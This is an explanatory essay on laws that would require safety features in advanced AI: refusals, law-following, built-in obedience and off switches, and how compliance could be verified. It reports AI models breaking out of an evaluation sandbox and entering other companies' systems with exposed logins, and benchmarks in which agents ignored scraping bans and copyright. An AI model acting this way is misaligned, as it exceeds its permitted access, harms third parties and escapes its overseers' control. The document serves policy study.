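# Requiring safety features in artificial general intelligence by law, and verifying that they are there

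## What it means to require a safety feature by law

A safety-feature requirement is a legal command about how a manufacturer builds a product. Car makers, for example, must fit seat belts in every car, before anyone is hurt. Some proposals would extend such laws to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Its builders would have to include features such as a refusal to help with certain tasks, a way to shut the system down, or a mark on whatever it produces. In 1993 the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed building obedience into the machine, and by 2026 requirements of this kind had appeared in California state law, a Chinese national standard and negotiations in the US Congress.

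An inspector can easily check a seat belt by opening the car door and pulling on it. Most of what lawmakers want from AI has no such simple check, partly because of what the law is trying to cover but mostly because of how developers make AI.

### Which systems the law would cover

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, defines AGI as AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. That definition works well enough in a survey but causes trouble in a statute, because a developer needs to know whether the duty applies before anyone has measured what the finished system can do. The US defence act of December 2025 sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for AGI but does not define the term. An earlier version, quoted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*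 (Kraus, 2026), referred to "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

Legislators therefore define which systems a law covers by things they can measure, such as computing power or revenue. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train. A House draft of June 2026 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither number measures intelligence, so these thresholds miss capable models trained with less compute and capable laboratories that earn less.

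### How developers make a model

Nearly all of these systems are built with deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a large web of simple computing units, joined by connections that each have a strength, called a weight. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When its output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

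Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does not train it to respond to requests in any particular way. Developers do that afterwards. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they reward outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalise the others. If the finished model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it does so because many rounds of this training shifted its weights until refusal became the likely response to such a question.

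An inspector of ordinary software can ask for the source code, find the line that forbids an action, and check that nothing else in the program bypasses it. An AI model usually has no such line. It is a file of billions of numbers, none of which means "do not help with weapons" by itself. The inspector also cannot check the model against an approved blueprint. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that training is so intricate that a developer cannot make exactly the same model twice, and that changing a single neuron can have unforeseeable consequences. An inspector can still compare two copies of the finished weights, but this shows only whether the files match, not how either copy will behave.

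The public rarely uses a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combined several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. The surrounding software is ordinary code, and some of it is there for safety, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Developers keep changing the code after release, and they also change the weights, often by further fine-tuning.

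### Disposition, component, output

A law can require any of three kinds of safety feature. The first is a disposition, meaning a tendency of the model, stored in its weights, to behave in a certain way. The second is a component around the model, such as a filter, a monitor that watches for signs of trouble, or an off switch. The third is a property of the output, such as a watermark that lets a detector recognise a picture as machine-made.

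The distinction between component and disposition has a long history. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the technical proposals of their day into external constraints on an AGI and designs that would make it safe from within. The distinction also appears in the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists filtering inputs and outputs as one example of a safety measure and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests as another.

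Which of these the law requires affects how compliance can be checked. An inspector can read a filter's code and watch it operate. Anyone with a sample and a working detector can check an output for a watermark. An inspector can check a disposition only by observing the model's behaviour, and only in situations that somebody thought to test. However, components are easier to remove than dispositions. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the filter, whereas removing a trained refusal takes further training. Developers tend to combine the layers so that one failure does little damage, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If a law requires only one layer, the developer decides how strong the others are.

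A law could, for example, require AI to refuse to help make biological weapons. According to Okaz's *أمريكا تتحرك لمنع نماذج الـ«AI» من المساعدة في تطوير أسلحة نووية وبيولوجية*, which recounts Reuters' reporting, US senators were discussing a similar requirement in September 2026. It would make developers design their products to prevent known catastrophic risks, including help with nuclear and biological weapons. According to the same article, Anthropic had found five cases in which researchers used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of such weapons. One researcher had worked with Claude for weeks on plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic closed the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

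If the law required a disposition, Anthropic would have to train Claude to refuse. If it required a component, the company would have to run a filter that catches the request or the answer. If it required a property of the output, the company could use any arrangement that keeps usable instructions from leaving the system.

### Design standards, performance standards and management rules

Regulators also have to choose how to word the requirement. A design standard names the part, such as a belt for every car seat. A performance standard sets the result, such as a limit on the forces on a dummy in a crash test at a given speed, and lets the manufacturer achieve it with any mix of belts, airbags and crumpling metal. A management rule requires the manufacturer to run a quality system, with written procedures for finding defects and records showing that staff follow them, but doesn't specify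 the part or the result.

Regulatory scholars generally prefer performance standards, such as a crash test, to design standards, such as a seat belt requirement. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues describe performance standards as accepted best practice but observe that agencies often default to design standards. Management rules, which direct firms to plan towards a public goal but let them choose how to reach it, came into the discussion later. Coglianese and Lazer studied their use in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection in *Management-Based Regulation*.

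*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national standard for public generative AI services, contains all three forms. It has been in effect since November 2025. Its assessment methods include a design standard, which calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. They also include a performance standard, under which a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Under a management rule, the provider must have a procedure for reassessing safety after every important update.

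American proposals of 2026 lean towards regulating how companies manage risk. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require companies that train the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verifiers, according to the summary in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Companies would still choose which safety features to build.

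Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make a serious argument for that restraint. A fixed rule presupposes that the regulator knows the right design or result, and they think no regulator can know this about a technology that has so many uses and changes so quickly. In their example, a developer can obey a ban on racial variables in AI tools while the model still discriminates, because it has learned the same pattern from postal codes. They are nearly as doubtful about performance tests for general-purpose models, though they would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brake.

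A refusal to help with biological weapons falls somewhere between the brake and the chatbot. The model is general, but the forbidden result is fairly narrow, so the argument from variety has less force here than against rules for AI at large. Management rules also have a weakness here, because a developer might follow its safety plan faithfully and still release a model that explains how to make a biological weapon. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 policy paper, argues that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but adapt less well, go out of date and invite box-ticking. It therefore recommends beginning mainly with principles under close oversight and moving towards rules as regulators learn.

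In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess eleven categories of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists rated mandatory safety standards among the least promising and voluntary standards among the most. The panel was small, and it answered well before the congressional talks of 2026. Its members judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a low rating may reflect doubts about Congress as much as doubts about the features.

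Other kinds of law do not specify how a model must be built. Liability makes a developer pay after harm has occurred. Disclosure rules make it publish what it knows, such as test results. A ban forbids the activity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence.

### What a checker has to find out

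If the refusal requirement becomes law, whoever checks compliance must ask whether the requirement is exact, whether the developer installed the feature, whether it works, and whether it is still in the copy now running.

"Refuse to help make biological weapons" is not an exact requirement, because even a lesson on how viruses spread helps a little. The bird flu experiments are a harder case, since similar work can serve pandemic preparedness. A requirement that an outsider could check would have to list topics, set the level of detail at which the model must stop, and settle whether a vaccine laboratory gets an exemption. Lawmakers have mostly left these decisions to others. The EU Code asks each developer for a specification that includes the topics on which its model should refuse, so the company decides what those topics are. The Senate talks had got as far as "reasonable" precautions,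 with the commerce secretary able to demand proof of them and send in government auditors. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

Checking that a safety feature is installed is simple if the feature is a filter. The inspector finds it in the system's code and confirms that every request passes through it. A trained refusal has no separate component to find, so the inspector has to rely on records. Assessors under the Chinese standard review training records for evidence of safety measures such as fine-tuning on safety examples. These records can show that the developer tried to train the system to refuse, but not that the training worked.

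To test whether the refusal works, someone has to question the model and count how often it refuses. The Chinese method draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and another 300 that it should answer. The second set is needed because a model that refused everything would pass the first. The 95 percent pass mark is lenient for weapons of mass destruction, since a model can give 15 dangerous answers in 300 and still pass, and a determined person can ask again. Such a person will also disguise the request, which is known as jailbreaking, so results on plainly worded questions may overstate how reliably the model refuses. The EU Code accordingly asks for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning.

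All of this evidence concerns the copy that the assessor tested. The developer may update the model afterward, or serve several versions at once with different safeguards. If it has published the weights, anyone can retrain their own copy. China requires providers to set up in-house reassessment after important updates. Under the EU Code, developers are expected to describe each version on the market and how its safeguards differ from the others'. In both cases, the developer reports what is running.

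Engineers call this kind of checking verification. It establishes that a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must or must not do, while validation establishes that the specification is the right one. Coglianese and Crum's example of the racial variables is a failure of validation, because an auditor could verify that no such variable was present and the discrimination would continue. The Chinese standard has a similar gap. Its list of 31 risks does not name biological weapons, so an assessor could build a question bank that satisfies the standard without any questions about them. A model could then score 100 percent on refusals and still help to make a pathogen more deadly. More questions from the same bank would not expose the problem. Noticing the missing entry takes knowledge of biology and of likely attackers as well as skill in testing software.

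## Laws that would build obedience into the machine

A list of forbidden topics covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Some proposals would therefore legally require machines to follow general rules of conduct, even in situations nobody foresaw. The best-known rules of this kind are the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

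### Moravec's built-in corporate law

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) proposed making an elaborate version of these laws compulsory. He expected fully automated companies to do nearly all the world's work by about 2050, while people lived on the taxes the companies paid. Voters would then depend on businesses run by minds far more capable than their own. Voters could still fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved, but Moravec thought they could also act beforehand by writing the law into the companies' software.

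Moravec's design separates planning from judging. A powerful planner generates possible actions and simulates their results. Much simpler modules then score each result as good or bad, and the scores determine what the company does. For example, a mining company's planner might propose dumping waste in a river to cut costs. If the simulation shows poisoned water downstream, a module that encodes environmental law would give that result a very low score, and the company would pick another plan. Lawmakers would dictate the contents of the scoring modules and leave the planner unregulated. Moravec suggested that the contents might be the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights for settling conflicts between them.

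This design would make inspection easier, because an inspector could read the small modules without understanding the planner. Today's language models aren't divided this way. Developers often use a separate scoring model during training, but the model they release uses a single set of weights for both planning and restraint. An inspector can only test a language model's obedience, because it is a disposition rather than a separate component as in Moravec's design.

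Moravec still expected that a planner searching for high-scoring actions would sometimes find one that satisfies the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. He called such actions "creative interpretations" and wanted a period of tuning to remove them. He also thought an accident or human malice might occasionally produce a rogue company. "Police" clauses in the built-in law would then make the law-abiding companies act together against it, by refusing to serve it or even by force. Antitrust clauses would break up any company that grew too large.

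In an interview with Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, the writer Charles Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first, which made the system fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, according to Elon University's database of predictions, and he added that everything would depend on how people made the machines and their laws. The police clauses look weakest against a shared fault. If every company runs the same modules, and those modules misread a law in the same way, no company will recognise another as an outlaw.

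### Turning "may not injure a human being" into a test

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) read Asimov's stories as experiments in engineering design and concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Many of the problems he found appear as soon as someone tries to write a rule that an inspector could check. For example, if a legislature forbade hospital delivery robots to injure a human being, a regulator would have to turn those words into a test.

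The regulator must first settle who counts as human. The robot uses software to label what its cameras show, so in practice the rule protects whatever the software labels as a person. An inspector can test the labelling with a few thousand photographs, but the rule doesn't protect a patient whom the software mistakes for a heap of blankets. The rule also gives power to whoever writes the definition. Clarke points out that a designer could define humans by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot would then obey the law while harming everyone else.

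"Injure" needs narrowing too. In one of the stories, a mind-reading robot treats disappointment as an injury, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. A regulator would probably limit the word to physical injuries that need treatment. That definition is reasonable for a delivery robot, but it would leave out most of the harm a chatbot can do.

Risk is harder to regulate, because a robot that moves among people always has some chance of hurting one. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot knocks the breath out of a girl as it snatches her from the path of a tractor. The regulator might ban any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing injury. A robot that takes 10,000 actions a day, each right at that limit, would still injure someone about once every hundred days, and a fleet of a thousand would injure about ten people a day without breaking the rule. The robot's own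 software also estimates the odds. An inspector can confirm that the robot stops when its estimate passes the limit, but it would take a long accident record to show whether the estimates are accurate.

Even a good estimate is based only on what one robot knows. In another of the stories Clarke discusses, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knowingly caused harm.

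The regulator would be tempted to drop the clause about inaction, since an inspector can check what a robot did much more easily than everything it might have done. In another Asimov story, officials remove the clause because their robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. A robot without it could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. But a robot with the clause would never deliver anything, because somebody is always in danger somewhere. The regulator would have to limit the duty to help, perhaps to people within five metres.

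Conflicts remain. Suppose the robot must choose between a one-in-ten risk of breaking one person's wrist and a one-in-10,000 risk of killing somebody else. If the regulator counts a death as 1,000 times as bad as a broken wrist, the two risks are equally bad. If the figure is 2,000, the robot should risk the wrist, and if it is 500, the robot should risk the death. The regulator can't avoid setting a number, because the robot will do something in any case. In the story that introduced the three laws, a robot walks in circles, stuck between an order to approach a danger and its drive to stay away.

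By now the requirement reads roughly as follows: the robot shall take no action that its own software rates as having more than a one-in-a-million chance of physically injuring anything it labels as a person, it shall help such persons within five metres, and it shall count one death as equal to 1,000 broken wrists. An inspector could check most of that, but a legislature would have trouble voting for it. The original sentence left all of these choices unstated. A formal specification, written in mathematical language, would state the choices exactly, but they would be just as hard to make. Clarke expected a political process to produce "fuzzy generalities" that no engineer could program.

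He also found that the three laws need further laws to keep robots subject to them. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, and another forbids robots to help build a robot that is exempt. Both are rules about verification, and Clarke wanted audits to back them up, since a programmer could hide a trapdoor in a robot that otherwise behaved well.

### Law-abiding machines or machines with good values

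The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about giving machines the right values and more about sharing a good law with them. He compares preparing for the future to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to sell wants neighbours who respect property and settle disputes peacefully, and has little reason to care what else they value. Hanson argues that if machines used the same law among themselves as they used with people, humans could live comfortably in a world they no longer ran.

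The main objection is that laws need judges to apply them. Hibbard argues in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that every legal system contains ambiguities and conflicts that take intelligence to resolve. The law is no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, but the cases will be too complex for human judges to handle. Hanson's retiree depends on the courts as much as on the neighbours, and somebody would have to decide what counts as theft in an economy that no human understood.

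Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, instead wanted the law to regulate what machines value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard answered with a draft rule in a May 2003 mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Any learning machine that can perform at least N operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, meaning the only thing that rewards its learning. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the reward.

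Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15, which a single high-end AI chip now reaches. He proposed two versions of enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. In the looser one, inspectors would join licensed private teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. His plan was unusually concrete for its time, and much of it has counterparts in later proposals.

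The weak point is the happiness detector, because "happiness" has to be translated for the machine just as "human being" does, and loses as much meaning in the process. Critics said that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, replied that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at telling humans from dolls, and that it should keep relearning what happiness looks like. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a machine may be able to distinguish dolls from people and still collect the reward if the reward program can't. Relearning might fix that program, but the program in use would then no longer be the one the inspectors approved.

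In *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), Weng, Chen and Sun proposed a middle way: a legal framework built around "safety intelligence", which was meant to handle the risks of robots that act on their own in unpredictable surroundings. They doubted that Asimov's three laws could be its foundation.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose using only negative rights, and only as limits on what an AI system may do in pursuit of its goals. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as an education. An action complies if a designated system of adjudication would rule that it does. The AI predicts that ruling for each plan it considers and discards the plans that would fail. Human adjudicators hear only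 a small minority of cases, and their decisions serve as the correct answers for training and testing.

Under this proposal, an inspector can measure how often the machine's predictions match the rulings. Nobody has to define "injure" in advance, because the adjudicators settle its meaning case by case. But the measurement is only as good as the sample of rulings, and there will be fewest rulings on the new kinds of action that worry people most. The proposal also assumes that future systems can predict the effects of their actions.

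### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers could leave the law as it stands and require developers to build AI that obeys it. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate a few laws into computer code. Language models can now read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, and future ones should be able to track changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

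The proposal covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they admit that a statute would need a less demanding definition. They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that helps the user and the risk of getting caught is low enough. They care most about obedience to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (compensation for harm). They don't require perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to run a legal risk.

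The sample provisions from O'Keefe and colleagues range from a developer's duty to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law to a ban on knowingly possessing one that doesn't. Another would make anyone who deploys a lawless agent strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). Their strictest proposal is for government, where an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before anyone could deploy it. Lawsuits after the event are a weak deterrent there, because officials and the state often have immunity. A human official may also refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but software has neither motive unless someone builds in a substitute. For private companies, they are undecided between requiring approval before release and something milder, such as disclosure.

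All this requires the law to treat an agent as something that can have duties. One objection is that an agent is a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could sense an impending murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. They would give agents duties but no rights, so agents wouldn't have to become legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for an existing analogue.

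A harder objection is that most crimes require intent, knowledge or something similar, and many people doubt that software has any of these. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer intent from outward evidence, and attribute it to corporations. A court could presume that an agent "knows" whatever information its user gave it. It could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Tests for hidden goals might one day add to the evidence. The reply works well for an agent that repeatedly talks a vulnerable person into sending money, but less well for negligence, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede. An inspector who wanted to score an agent on such laws would have to decide in every test case whether it had the required mental state.

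Proposals to build obedience to the law into AI agents leave some questions open. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that an agent could predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court. The prediction would also have to exclude the chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. And if every agent follows the courts, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them with one ruling.

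More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records the complaint that legislators write many laws assuming that nobody will enforce them fully. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws that they support. The workshop also asked whether an agent should follow a statute's text or its purpose, which is Moravec's problem of creative interpretation again. An agent that follows the text will use loopholes, while one that follows the purpose has more room to decide what the law means. An agent might also break one law by trying to obey another. If it has learned that men commit more violent crime than women, it may try to avoid aiding a crime by refusing a man a request that it would grant a woman, which could break discrimination law.

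### Knowing the law and obeying it

Models' legal knowledge has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in *Law-Following AI* that GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades on law school exams by spring 2025. Models can now supply much of the common sense that Hibbard thought only a judge could.

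AI systems have not automatically obeyed the law. Researchers now study the problem in a field called legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of their content. Sites publish these bans in their terms of service and in robots.txt, a file for automated visitors. Agents given neutral instructions complied less than 5 percent of the time.

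*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on realistic commercial tasks in which they could choose copyrighted material. Agents often put the task ahead of the law, but explicit instructions to comply cut violations sharply in every family of models. When copyright wasn't mentioned, human participants chose copyrighted works about as often as the proprietary models did, but when told to comply, they did so better than any model.

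These results suggest that legislators could require developers to include an instruction to obey the law in every agent's default settings, which developers could do with little effort. It would help with users who don't care either way. It would do little against a user who wants the law broken, because open-weight models chose far more copyrighted material when the user told them to disregard legal constraints. Proprietary models resisted such instructions better, so the weakness isn't inherent in the technology. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which covers 600 categories of harmless-sounding request in six areas of EU law, found that giving agents the text of the relevant regulation also helped but didn't guarantee compliance. The benchmark doesn't cover tasks with several steps, so a good score would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave when working alone for a day.

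### The rules that companies already write

AI companies already train their models on written rules of behaviour, some of which mention the law. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, quotes two of these documents. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude favoured the response least associated with planning or engaging in illegal activity. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 required models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions. Both companies have revised their documents since the paper quoted them.

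OpenAI's wording would be easier for an inspector to check than Anthropic's. It is a rule that a model can break, so an inspector could count violations after settling which country's laws are "applicable". Anthropic's wording compares two answers, which suits a training method that picks the better one, but the better answer may still be illegal. Neither wording shows how the model behaves. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly refused 85 to 99 percent of requests that broke its content rules and answered 71 to 85 percent of those that didn't. Those figures measure obedience to the company's own policy, which may be stricter or looser than the law.

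A statute could set stricter requirements for such documents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow, and any tests of how reliably the agents follow them. Outsiders could then compare the agents' behaviour with those instructions. Lawmakers could go further and name the laws that every specification must include, or forbid developers to let users turn off the instruction to follow them. An early draft of the EU's Code of Practice instead listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider. It defined lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of a person in a similar position.

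### Whether a US court would allow it

An American developer could challenge a law of this kind under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. The argument depends on treating computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

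The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did. Under that test, a rule must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary.

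*Corley* helps a government that wants to require agents to refuse to move stolen money, because that requirement concerns what the software does. It also helps the government that people don't use model weights, which are billions of numbers, to communicate ideas to each other, as programmers do with source code. A law that dictated the wording of a company's written specification would look much more like compelled speech, because the specification is ordinary prose. So would a law that told a chatbot which opinions to express.

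These cases all concern the government stopping someone from publishing code. It is less clear whether the government can force a company to write code. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to bypass the passcode protections on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the government dropped the case before the judge decided the question.

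Disclosure rules are also somewhat vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with a challenge to parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A list of the statutes an agent follows is more factual and less controversial than those reports, but a developer would certainly cite the case. The constitutional objection is weakest for agents that a government buys for its own offices, which is where O'Keefe and colleagues most want the requirement. A government can specify what it buys, as it does with other equipment.

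## Required off switches

An off-switch law requires only that a model's operator can stop, slow or restrict the model, so it does not have to settle how the model should behave. The switch is outside the weights, so an inspector can ask someone to press it. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch". In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required one. By the end of 2026, after AI models broke out of a test and into another company's computers, he was proposing one himself, and a bill in Congress would also have required one.

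### What there is to switch off

A leading AI model runs as many copies at once, on thousands of chips in several data centres, and software sends each user's request to an available copy. Engineers call answering these requests inference. The operator can interrupt inference at several points, but interrupting it at any one point leaves part of the system running.

| Measure | What stops | What keeps running |
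|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | New conversations and tasks | Tasks already under way, unless the operator ends those too |
| Revoke access | One user, customer or agent | The same model, for everyone else |
| Cut computing power | Some copies, or part of their speed | The model, more slowly and with all its abilities |
| Disable one ability | Web browsing, for example, or running code | Everything else, including what the model knows about the forbidden task |
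| Return to an earlier version | The faulty version | An older model, which may share the fault |
| Full shutdown | Every copy the operator controls | Copies elsewhere, and programs the model has already started on other machines |

Programs that keep running after a model is shut down matter most with agents, which act by sending commands to other computers. Suppose an agent rents a server and starts a program there that tries stolen passwords on a bank's website. The program no longer needs the model, so it keeps trying passwords after the operator shuts the model down. Somebody also has to close the server account or cancel the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent was using.

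The software company MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account.

Even a full shutdown normally leaves the weights in storage. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, and the operator can use them to restart the model if the shutdown was a mistake. But because the model can be restarted, someone has to make sure it stays off.

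### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made an off switch a condition of training a large model. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar power over the machines their customers rented. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance.

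Under the bill, the developer decided when to use the switch, and its safety plan had to describe the conditions for a shutdown. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, which mattered because no company can stop a copy on a stranger's computer. Critics still feared that the bill would squash the open-source AI community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*.

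Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that Newsom mainly objected to the bill covering all large models, however risky or harmless, instead of high-risk models of every size. He also warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. These objections concern the bill's scope and would apply equally to a rule about testing or record-keeping, but the veto also ended the bill's off-switch requirement. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, but not to be able to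 shut down their models.

### The events of June and July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to look for advanced ways of exploiting software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The models got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They then moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). They used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

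The incident became the main argument for off-switch laws, though an awkward one. OpenAI presumably could have stopped its models at any point in those four days, but it seems to have lacked a timely warning that it needed to. California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The federal government had already shown in June that it could take a model offline without an off-switch law. The Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over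 these systems but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill would impose duties on any company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This can include a company that sells access to somebody else's model. A newcomer would be exempt at first, however powerful its model, because it would have no revenue from the year before. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions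 of covered systems and companies every year, so it could close that gap.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

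The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use these capabilities. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get its own button or direct access to a company's servers.

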